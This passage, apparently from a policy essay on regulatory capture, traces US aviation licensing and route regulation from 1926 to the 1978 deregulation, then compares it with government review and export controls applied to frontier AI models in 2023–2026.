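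Insurance premiums are a better clue. In February 1929 MacCracken told an audience that premiums had fallen by 40 percent since the rules took effect, while policies covered more. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so their prices are better evidence than a regulator's opinion. But the 40 percent figure comes from MacCracken, a regulator who was praising his own department's work.

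Even if the fall was that large, licensing was only one possible cause. The government was also improving the routes. By January 1929 it had lit the last dark stretch of the transcontinental airway, which the Post Office had begun lighting before the act. Weather reports began to travel by teletype in July 1928. By June 1929 seven radio beacons were guiding pilots between Omaha and New York and between Key West and Havana. Planes were also changing, from fabric-covered biplanes to the metal airliners of the 1930s. The act funded some of these improvements, so it may have made flying safer even if the licenses did little.

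Passengers continued to die. Time's *Transport* column called December 1936 and January 1937 the grimmest two months in the history of American flying. After five major crashes, the Commerce Department summoned about 200 industry leaders to Washington to look for the causes.

### Small operators and newcomers

The rules probably cost barnstormers more, relative to their income, than they cost established companies. A barnstormer had to get an old plane through inspection and have a licensed mechanic repair it, and he had few passengers to spread the cost over. Some barnstormers must have given up, though nobody seems to have counted them. Others could avoid the rules by staying within one state.

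The figures on new entrants are better, and they show rapid growth. More than 17,000 people applied for pilot licenses between May 1926 and December 1928. Makers also had to get a type certificate, the department's approval of a design, before they could sell a new model for commercial use. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* gives the running total:

| Date | Type certificates issued |
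|---|---|
| June 30, 1927 | 9 |
| June 30, 1928 | 47 |
| June 30, 1929 | 170 |
| January 15, 1930 | 287 |

One maker could hold several certificates, so the table does not show how many firms entered. Charles Lindbergh's flight from New York to Paris in May 1927 also contributed much to the growth, setting off a boom in aviation shares. More than 80 percent of the pilot applications came after the flight. The rules did not prevent a boom, though there might have been even more new pilots and designs without them.

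The established makers evidently cared more about selling planes to new pilots than about keeping out new makers, because they asked for looser rules when business turned bad. In the autumn of 1930, during the Depression, about 100 manufacturers and operators met Clarence Young, MacCracken's successor. Time's *Aeronautics* column reported that the makers wanted cheaper medical examinations for private pilots, inspections at their own factories instead of at eight designated stations, and freedom to make small design changes without approval. They also opposed a proposed limit on landing speeds. Young promised to cooperate but insisted that planes still had to meet the minimum standard.

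Young complained that conflicting state and local laws were still impeding the industry. The makers had wanted a federal law partly to avoid such conflicts.

### The airlines' requests of 1938

The industry continued to help write the rules. In the mid-1930s, Time reported, about 100 airline officials, pilots and insurance men spent two days in Washington with the regulators and agreed almost unanimously on a new set of rules. In 1935 a group of airlines, with the government's encouragement, set up the first three air traffic control centers, which the government took over the following year.

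In 1938 Congress moved safety regulation to a new agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, and gave it control of airline routes. That September agency officials met with the airlines in Chicago for two days, and the airlines' trade association then sent a list of recommendations. The agency's *Memorandum Concerning Air Carrier Operations Safety Procedure* (1938) contains the list and the staff's replies.

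The airlines wrote that they had chosen every item strictly for safety and that any economic benefit was incidental. In most items, they asked the government to pay for something, such as direction-finding stations, equipment for landing in bad weather, more weather reports or better airports. The staff supported nearly all of these. The agency had already decided to buy three direction finders, for Newark, Pittsburgh and Washington, and the staff wanted to speed up the work.

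The staff resisted when two airlines, Mid-Continent and Braniff, asked for looser rules. The airlines wanted to operate in the Dakotas and southern Texas when the clouds were as low as 600 feet, instead of the required 800. They argued that the land there was flat and that low clouds could last for days. The staff looked up past accidents near those routes, found that seven had happened in hazardous weather and two more in questionable weather, and advised caution.

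The airlines also wanted the agency to announce that it would not penalize anyone for breaking a rule when doing so was obviously safer. This was reasonable, since a pilot who is afraid of a fine may follow a rule into danger. The staff replied that if the people being regulated could decide when to obey, "such regulations are a waste of words", and that the agency should rewrite any unsafe rule.

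Both sides moved toward slower flights. After a further meeting in October, the staff recommended that airliners cruise at half power, which would slow a Douglas DC-3 to about 165 miles an hour from departure to arrival. Flying slower would improve safety, save fuel and reduce engine wear. The airlines had already promised to lengthen some schedules. An airline that slowed down alone would risk losing passengers to a faster one, so each had a reason to want all of them to slow down. Some British mill owners had wanted a legal limit on working hours for the same reason.

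Nothing on the airlines' list would have made it harder to start a new airline. The requests for weaker rules come closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but the staff recommended against the most important of them. The airlines complained that many existing rules were in force over their protests, despite the conferences.

### The five questions

The aircraft industry asked for a federal law in 1921, when no harsh one was in prospect, so it was not merely trying to avoid something worse. Hoover wanted the law as much as the aircraft makers did. The Morrow Board and the president got it through Congress.

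MacCracken, an airmail company's lawyer, drafted much of the act and then ran the agency that wrote the detailed rules. This looks like a stronger case of industry authorship than anything in the 1887 railroad act. It still doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has shown that his text moved policy away from what the public needed. The ban on exclusive rights to airways and the strict deadlines for refusals both helped newcomers.

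Established aircraft makers and airlines gained public confidence and taxpayer-funded airways, which new firms could also use. Barnstormers who crossed state lines were probably worse off.

Passengers probably got some of the protection they were promised, but accident counts and insurance premiums can't show how much of it came from licensing.

New firms could still enter, because the law set no limit on the number of pilots, planes or makers, and many applied. By 1930 the main obstacle for a new airline was money. Time magazine wrote that year that no passenger line could expect to make a profit without an airmail contract, and the postmaster general decided who got those.

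## Airline routes: the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938

Under the 1926 act, any firm with licensed pilots and planes could start carrying passengers between states. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 also required an economic license, a certificate like the one Congress had required of interstate truckers since 1935. The airlines had asked for this requirement. Congress repealed it in 1978, after economists had compared results under it with results in two states where it did not apply.

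### Dividing up the mail

The first American airlines depended on government mail contracts. The Post Office gave the first four-year contracts, due to expire in 1929, to many small companies with short routes. Walter Brown, President Hoover's postmaster general, wanted a few financially secure airlines that could each fly coast to coast. "A bankrupt is a poor person to do business with," he explained (Legal History Blog, 2022). William MacCracken, who had drafted much of the 1926 act, was by then one of several private lawyers for the airlines most likely to win the long routes. He drafted the McNary-Watres Act of April 1930, which let Brown carry out his plan.

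Brown then invited only the existing mail carriers to a series of meetings about the new routes, which critics later called the spoils conferences. *David L. Behncke, The Airline Pilots, and the New Deal* (Cohen, 2000) describes the testimony of a man from a small airline with no mail contract who walked into one of the meetings. He said a participant told him that those present had authority to draw up a new airmail system for the country, and they threw him out. Most of the contracts went to three large holding companies, which also owned aircraft makers.

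The historian van der Linden (2002), in *Airlines and Air Mail*, defends Brown as a regulator who used mail money to build a national network without the waste of the early railroads. He points out that Congress had debated the policy and that the comptroller general approved the contracts. In his view, Brown deliberately excluded weak companies to serve the public. That may well have been Brown's motive, but the excluded airlines had little chance to show what they could do.

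In 1934 a Senate committee under Hugo Black, a Democrat, concluded that airlines had routinely won their airmail contracts through fraud and conspiracy. President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the contracts that February and ordered the army to fly the mail. Its pilots had little experience with this work, and five of them died in the first week. Time magazine counted twelve deaths in eleven weeks.

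Roosevelt had to give the mail back to private airlines. A law passed in June 1934 required competitive bidding and broke up the holding companies. Van der Linden finds that the same strong airlines soon dominated again. But their contracts now lasted only one year, so they could not count on the income.

### What the airlines asked for

The scheduled airlines left the manufacturers' trade association in the mid-1930s and formed their own, the Air Transport Association. Its president, Colonel Edgar Gorrell, testified repeatedly before Congress in 1937 and 1938. He said investors had lost half of the $125 million they had put into airlines, and he blamed excessive competition. "Without your immediate help," he told a House committee, "this industry as we now know it cannot exist."

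Bluestone (1953), in *The Problem of Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines*, writes that the public had demanded railroad regulation, whereas the airlines "pleaded for" their own. He had worked as an economist for the agency that regulated the airlines and thought they had too much competition, so he had no reason to embarrass them. The airlines' losses were probably real, but Gorrell's figure doesn't show what caused them. The airlines had also been through the Depression and lost their mail contracts.

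The airlines already knew how a certificate could keep out a rival, because some states required one. In the early 1930s Errett Cord's Century Pacific Lines asked Arizona for permission to carry passengers between Douglas, Tucson and Phoenix. American Airways opposed it. Time reported three arguments from American, none about safety: that it had pioneered the territory, that its three daily round trips between Tucson and Phoenix were enough, and that the newcomer threatened its investment.

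Two government departments objected to a federal certificate. In December 1936 the Commerce Department said it was "unalterably opposed" to one while the industry was young and had too little competition to develop its traffic. A few months later the Post Office Department warned that certificates would most likely produce monopolies.

### What the pilots and the president wanted

The pilots' union, which had about 1,000 members in 1938, wanted Congress to protect its members' pay. In 1934 a federal labor board had settled a dispute with a ruling called Decision 83. It gave pilots base pay, an hourly rate that rose with the speed of the plane, a payment for each mile flown at more than 100 miles an hour, and extra pay for dangerous terrain. Pilots' pay therefore rose automatically as planes got faster. The ruling also limited pilots to 85 hours of flying a month.

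Gorrell argued that pilots no longer needed this protection because they had since won the right to bargain collectively. The airlines drafted a clause for the House bill that would have kept Decision 83 only until the two sides negotiated contracts. The union's president, David Behncke, persuaded Congress to drop the clause and make the ruling a permanent minimum. It was still the legal minimum in 1971.

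Roosevelt's administration wanted to keep control of aviation close to the White House because of its importance to national defense. Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada wanted to give control to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the president did not control. Representative Clarence Lea of California proposed a separate agency. His revised bill was based on the administration's proposals, which a committee of officials from several departments had worked out. Lea told the House that "unbridled and unregulated competition" among airlines was a public menace.

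The final act created the five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. The president appointed the members but, at McCarran's insistence, could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Accounts of who wrote the act conflict. Michael Levine's 1976 article *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* attributes the draft to a lawyer for the Air Transport Association. Levine, a former lawyer at the Board, was campaigning for repeal, and he neither names the drafter nor gives evidence. Officials clearly did some of the work. The Truman Library's *Neal, George C. Papers* describes a government lawyer's collection from the period on aviation policy and the drafting of aviation laws. According to Archives West's *Samuel E. Gates Papers, 1930-1961*, another lawyer, Samuel Gates, helped frame the act and later represented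 American Airlines. What happened to the labor clause shows that the airlines drafted at least some of the text and that Congress was willing to discard it.

### The certificate and the grandfather clause

To get the certificate that U.S. Congress (1938) created, an applicant had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service properly, and the Authority had to find that "the public convenience and necessity" required the service. Otherwise, the Authority had to refuse. It had to publish each application, and any interested person, including a competitor, could file a protest.

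The first test resembles a safety license. Under the second, a rival could admit that the newcomer was competent and still get it turned away. FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998), written by a former transportation official, explains that a new airline on a route nearly always takes passengers from the airline already there, and that the Board came to treat this loss as evidence against the application. The test therefore protected existing airlines rather than competition.

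An airline already in business did not have to pass the second test. Under the grandfather clause, it only had to apply within 120 days and show that it had been flying continuously since May 14, 1938. It then received a certificate for its existing routes, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. The president signed the act 40 days after May 14, so an airline started after the signing could not qualify. The certificates had no expiry date. Congress had given truckers a similar clause three years earlier.

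The act also regulated prices and dealings between airlines:

- **Fares.** An airline had to publish its fares, charge exactly those fares and give 30 days' notice of any change. The regulator could reject a change.
- **Mergers.** Airlines needed approval to merge. The Cord interests had once held 13 of the 26 mail contracts, largely through mergers, and Congress wanted to prevent a repetition.
- **Agreements.** Airlines could make agreements with one another, including pools, if the regulator approved them. Railroads had asked for legal pools in 1879.
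- **Mail pay.** The regulator set each airline's pay for carrying mail partly according to how much money the airline needed.

The last provision gave the government its own reason to turn newcomers away. Suppose an airline needs $2 million a year to cover its costs and a reasonable profit, and it takes in $1.6 million from passengers. Its mail pay would be $400,000. If a new airline then takes away $100,000 of that passenger revenue, and the first airline's costs stay the same, its mail pay rises to $500,000 at taxpayers' expense.

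Under the act, no certificate could restrict an airline's right to change its schedules or equipment, so the regulator could not limit how many flights an airline offered on its own routes. Because of this clause, the airlines later lost much of what the rest of the act gave them.

### Who got in during the next forty years

When the act passed, 16 trunk lines flew the main routes between large cities, and the grandfather clause secured their positions. Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, put the air travel market at more than 240 times its 1938 size. Seventy-nine companies had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often offering lower fares, and the Board had granted none. By 1978 ten of the original 16 were left, and they had about 90 percent of the market.

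The Board did allow more competition among the airlines it had already admitted. Bluestone reports that 41 percent of passenger traffic was on competitive routes in 1940 and 63.5 percent in 1950. The airlines asked for many more routes. In 1943 the Board had almost 350 applications, which together would have made the network ten times as large. The Board could have turned down most of these for reasons other than protecting existing airlines, but that doesn't explain why it refused every would-be trunk airline for decades.

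One of the best-known applicants was World Airways, a charter company that applied in the mid-1960s to fly between the Los Angeles area and New York for $79. Levine, who worked at the Board at the time, calculated with an economist that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with its planes two thirds to three quarters full. The Board never held a hearing on the application and eventually dismissed it because the record had gone "stale". World applied again, at $89. By 1976 the regular fare was $174.

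The 86 new airlines that Ascik counts as entering the industry since 1938 mostly did work that the trunk lines did not want:

- **Local airlines.** In July 1944 the Board began what it called an experiment in service to small, isolated towns, as the economist Eads describes. Eight regional airlines were operating by 1975.
- **Charter airlines.** Pilots returning from the Second World War bought surplus planes and sold cheap flights. The Board required their flights to be irregular, so they could not offer the public a fixed schedule. Ten charter airlines, called supplementals, remained in 1975.
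- **Freight airlines.** Four companies won certificates in 1949, one of them for southern Texas only.

In air freight, newcomers offered customers much lower prices. Ales tells the story from their side in *The Position of the Freight Carriers Before the Civil Aeronautics Board*. At the start of 1946 American Airlines charged about 35 cents to carry a ton of freight one mile. A new company, Slick Airways, started that March at 18 cents and soon cut its price to 14. Air freight grew from 1.2 million ton-miles in 1945 to 116 million in 1948. The passenger airlines gained too, carrying 70 million of those ton-miles, but they fought the newcomers throughout. They cut their own freight prices until the Board set a minimum, and they opposed the newcomers' certificates through 65 days of hearings. By the time the Board decided, three years after most of the companies had applied, only a few were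 still in business.

### Fares in California and Texas

The Board's economic powers covered flights between states and flights that carried mail. An airline that stayed inside one state and carried no mail could set its fares without asking the Board. California and Texas were large enough to support such airlines, and both had cities far enough apart to make flying worthwhile. Levine compared their fares early in 1976 with the Board's fares on the same routes:

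| Route | Fare set by the Board | Fare inside the state |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco | $44.00 | $22.50 |
| Dallas to San Antonio | $37.00 | $25.00 in working hours, $15.00 on nights and weekends |

In California the two fares could apply to the same flight, depending on whether the passenger bought the ticket inside the state. The difference therefore can't be due to weather, distance or city size.

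The economist William Jordan had already made a similar comparison for 1965. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), he found that fares between northeastern cities would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board. In *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975), Jordan wrote that the Board had allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 percent above the unregulated level. The two statements roughly agree, since a $100 fare that would have been $53 without regulation is 89 percent above the unregulated level.

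Ascik reports a reasonable reply from the Board's defenders. The intrastate airlines flew short, busy routes back and forth, so their crews could sleep at home, and they had no duty to serve small towns. A national airline could not do all of this. Jordan's comparison also covered only a few routes. Theodore Keeler, another economist, tried to get around this problem by modeling what flights cost and predicting unregulated fares in 30 large interstate markets. He tested the model on the California routes, where unregulated fares were available. By the mid-1970s, estimates of what regulation cost the public ranged from half a billion to three billion dollars a year. In 1977 Congress's auditors put the possible saving at $1.4 billion.

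### Half-empty planes

These high fares did not make the airlines rich. In *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?*, Alfred Kahn, an economist who ran the Board in the late 1970s, puts the trunk lines' average return on equity at 3 percent for the first half of the 1970s. According to Ascik, the airlines did worst among the top thirty industries.

The airlines could not cut fares without permission, so they competed by adding flights. Suppose three airlines share a route with 600 passengers a day, and the Board has fixed the fare at $100. Each flight has 100 seats and costs $3,000 to operate. Passengers choose the flight that leaves at the most convenient time, so each airline's share of passengers matches its share of flights.

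If three airlines each fly a route three times a day, the planes are two thirds full and each airline earns $11,000. If one of them adds a fourth flight, it has four of the ten flights and earns $12,000, while each rival's profit falls to $9,000. The rivals then add a fourth flight too, and all three earn $8,000 with planes half full. Adding a fifth flight still raises profit for the first airline to do it. Once everyone has five, the planes are 40 percent full and each airline earns $5,000. Passengers have paid the same fare throughout, and much of the profit has gone on fuel, crews and aircraft.

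Actual occupancy followed the same pattern. The trunk lines filled 55 percent of their seats in 1974 and 53 percent in 1975, and less than half on cross-country routes. These percentages would have been lower if airlines had not removed seats to make planes more comfortable. Levine noted that the usual DC-10 had about 250 seats, though its makers had designed it for about 350. Some airlines installed piano bars. The Board calculated fares assuming planes would be 55 percent full, so passengers also paid for the empty seats.

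Bluestone and Levine agreed that the planes were too empty but proposed different remedies. Bluestone estimated that competition had cost the trunk lines at least $84 million in 1953, partly because several airlines divided traffic that one could have carried on fuller planes. He wanted the Board to reduce the number of competitors. Levine wanted it to stop controlling fares. He argued that an airline that could win passengers by charging less would have to fill its planes to cover its costs, and that most travelers would accept fewer flights for a cheaper ticket. People were already joining bird-watching societies just to qualify for cheap charter flights to Europe. The California and Texas airlines filled more of their seats, which supports Levine's argument.

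From 1970 the Board tried something close to Bluestone's remedy. It approved agreements, much like the old railroad pools, in which the two or three airlines on a route promised to offer fewer seats. Without the Board's approval, these agreements would probably have broken the antitrust laws. By 1975 they covered 29 percent of the traffic of the three largest airlines.

Employees and suppliers also got some of the money. Pilots kept the speed-based pay formula of Decision 83 and, after the war, added a payment for heavier planes. A Delta pilot who moved from a propeller-driven DC-7 to a DC-8 jet got a 41 percent raise. Aircraft makers sold more planes, at least in the short run, because the airlines flew so many extra flights.

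### The case for the Board

The airlines' main argument against reform was that profits on busy routes paid for service to small towns. In 1975 the Air Transport Association told the Senate that reform would end 272 nonstop trunk routes and 826 subsidized regional ones, and raise federal subsidies from $70 million a year to more than $1 billion. Levine doubted that the airlines were losing money on the routes they said they supported. American Airlines claimed to be losing money between Boston, New York and Washington, yet it flew those routes many times a day and had not asked to leave them. The Board's figures for 1976 show that 124 of the 500 largest nonstop markets where airlines held certificates had no service, so an airline could evidently leave a route without much difficulty.

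Stability is a better argument. Passenger airlines with certificates had little reason to fear bankruptcy in the 1940s, and investors who had lost money in the 1930s would have valued that. Van der Linden regards protecting the early airlines as a sensible way to develop an infant industry, but the industry was no longer an infant once it had grown 240-fold. Protection also did not produce steady profits. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the airlines lost about $100 million.

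The encyclopedia entry *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)* recounts McCarran's argument that only a nonpolitical agency could make flying safe. This was a good reason for an independent safety regulator but not for limiting the number of airlines. The act's safety rules covered any flight on a federal airway, while its economic rules applied only to interstate transport and to mail. Intrastate airlines therefore had to meet federal safety standards but did not need a certificate of public convenience and necessity, and they still charged about half the Board's fares.

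### Repeal

In the early 1970s the Board grew stricter. Kahn writes that for almost six years it had a policy of refusing to hear any application for changed routes. Continental waited eight years to fly between San Diego and Denver, and succeeded only because a federal court ordered the Board to allow it. Federal Express, which could enter the cargo business only with small planes, had to fly two small jets side by side on its busiest routes because the Board refused to let it use one larger jet.

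Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in February 1975, after the Board had proposed new limits on cheap charter flights. The government's first witness, who wrote the FindLaw account, recalls that he and Kennedy's counsel, the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, prepared the questions and his answers the night before. President Ford's administration sent Congress a bill that October. Most airlines opposed it, but their warnings had become hard to believe. In 1974 the Air Transport Association had told Congress that a bill to allow more charter flights would be "the beginning of the end" of the nation's air system. The Board allowed such flights anyway, and within two years United, the largest airline, was benefiting from them the most.

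Levine predicted in 1976 that the reform would fail, because the airlines, the aircraft makers, the regulators and many members of Congress all gained from the existing system. In October 1977 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by 11 votes to 2, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act the following year. It phased out control of routes and fares, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. A new airline now had to show only that it was fit, willing and able, which was the first of the two tests in the 1938 Act.

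Levine reconsidered his theory after the repeal in *Revisionism Revised?*. If regulation belonged to the industry, as Stigler held, the industry should have been able to keep it. Levine suggested that bad regulation may sometimes be a mistake that a democracy can correct once people understand it. A defender of Stigler could answer that the airlines had less to lose by 1978 because they had spent so much of their gain on half-empty planes. But the airlines fought hard to keep the system, so they must have thought it was still worth something.

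### The five questions

The airlines asked for the act, and there was little sign of public demand for it. They wanted to escape the one-year mail contracts of 1934, not to head off a stricter bill. The pilots' union supported them on most points but opposed them on pay.

Several groups drafted the act, and there is little evidence that the airlines' lawyers wrote all of it. The airlines got the certificate and the grandfather clause but lost on the labor clause. The act comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because in 1936 the Commerce Department opposed what the airlines wanted, and government policy moved to their position after they lobbied for it. Congress might still have acted without them, since it had just imposed the same system on trucking.

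The established airlines gained protection from newcomers, but they spent much of the benefit competing with one another. Pilots kept more of their gains than the airlines did. Business travelers, who valued frequent flights and seldom paid their own fares, also benefited.

Congress had promised the public a sound air system at reasonable charges. The system grew quickly, but passengers on busy routes paid far more than they would have without the Board. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the economic rules look like strong capture because the public was better off without them. Congress kept the safety rules, which do not look like strong capture.

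New firms could fly freight, charters or short routes to small towns, but not the main routes between states. After 1950, 79 companies applied for trunk certificates. Others probably saw what had happened to World Airways and did not apply.

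## Government approval of AI models: from the 2023 license proposals to the 2026 release reviews

Congress has never required a license to build or sell an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them for all users. Two weeks later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restricted the launch of a new model at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right have called this licensing without a law. The White House says its review of new models is voluntary.

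The dispute is about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. People have proposed licensing them since 2023, but have sometimes meant different things by a license.

### What a government could license

A developer trains a model, which can take months on tens of thousands of chips, and then releases it to customers. A government could require permission before training, before release, or before a company enters the business.

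A license to train lets the regulator stop a dangerous model before anyone can steal or misuse it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the regulator has to judge the developer's plans and the size of the computation.

A license to release a model resembles the type certificate that aircraft makers have needed since the 1920s. The regulator can test the finished model, but by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. Approval is also hard to reverse for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

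A company license covers a developer's security, staff and testing practices, and the regulator can withdraw it if the company becomes careless. But the regulator has to trust the company's handling of models it never examines.

Any of these could be a safety license. None of the 2023 proposals called for an economic license like those the Civil Aeronautics Board issued to airlines.

### The proposals of 2023

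On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He recommended independent audits and a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that Congress should avoid slowing down smaller companies and open-source developers. Under a threshold like this, small firms avoid the fixed costs that closed the workshops in the lamp example until they grow large enough to compete with the leaders.

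No strict American law was in prospect, so Altman was not trying to head one off. He was less welcoming toward the law the European Union was then finishing. Later that month he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon softened the remark. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. OpenAI had more serious rivals by then than in 2023, so if it had wanted licenses mainly to keep rivals out, it should have wanted them more. But the new administration disliked regulation, and Altman may have changed his position to suit it.

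In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired that year's hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and of models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test their models before release and report harmful incidents. The senators and their staff wrote the framework after hearing from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, supported it.

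The most detailed case for licensing was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford, and 23 co-authors. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that would need the licenses, and most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. The paper argued that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. It said governments needed a process for setting safety standards, a register that let them see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the development or release of frontier models. It also recognized the danger of regulatory capture.

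Congress enacted none of this. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs but not to get permission for them, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers that use more than a set amount of computing would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, or pay steep daily fines.

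### The order of June 2, 2026

The Trump administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In May several large companies agreed to share unreleased models with the government for review. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that officials were not blocking releases, but that the reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public.

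Some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the administration drafted an order in May and shelved it, then Trump signed a revised version on June 2. Both versions ruled out a mandatory license.

The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the review as follows:

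- The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
- If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", a first group of outside users.
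- The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help the operators of critical infrastructure repair their software first.

Nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the substantial procedures it creates, including the classified tests and the review period. The White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

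The order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave rejected applicants the right to a prompt hearing. An AI developer that disagrees with the NSA's classification has no comparable remedy, because the classification is not officially a refusal.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs an export license for a particular product without first making a rule for the whole industry. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time the government had applied export controls to AI models in this way. Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer Mythos and a second model, Fable, or to give any foreigner access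 to them, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreigners. The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's description, according to which the letter cited national security.

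The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added more safeguards while the controls were in force and planned to restore access on July 1.

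Anthropic needed a license for those 18 days, even though the June 2 order described review as voluntary. The order's disclaimer applied only to its own section on frontier models. The Commerce Department's export powers come from a different law, which already allowed it to require licenses.

This route is also quicker than openly creating a licensing system. *Governing AI R&D*, a 2025 legal analysis, concludes that if an agency tried to require approval for AI models, the largest obstacles would be the constraints that administrative law puts on rulemaking. A letter to one company avoids most of those constraints.

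### OpenAI's restricted preview

On June 26, when Anthropic's models had been off the general market for two weeks, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working toward a general release as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

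These statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 12 days, well within the 30 days that the order allows for a review. As far as the public knows, OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

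### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review, and they finished by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On August 4, administration staff went over the finished framework with industry. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), those present included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement.

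The White House did not publish the framework. The threshold for a covered model and the tests behind it are classified, but the framework is not. The Next Web quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Companies were encouraged to submit models close to release, not early versions. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

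The framework also leaves out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Nolan writes that this could either help or hurt the companies that release them. Those trying to catch up with the leaders avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has examined, and the makers of open models are unsure whether they can submit theirs.

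Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer. A bank or a hospital may treat the government's review as a mark of quality, as aircraft makers hoped passengers would treat federal certificates. A software start-up looking for a cheap model is less likely to care. The exemption has another drawback because the open models that worry Washington most come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The 1926 act left a similar gap for barnstormers.

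In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules for AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led the campaign. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, since smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had still not released the framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

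Keeping the review rules secret is harder to defend than classifying the test. Publishing the test could help someone train a model to pass it, or show attackers which skills the government fears most. Publishing the rules on how long a review takes, who conducts it and how a company applies would reveal much less. A small developer that expects to reach the frontier next year needs to know those rules now.

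### Is this a licensing system?

Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they amount to one. The government decides what standard a model has to meet, who gets it first and when everybody else does. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. Nolan quotes his complaint about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expects to be more burdensome than anything under Biden.

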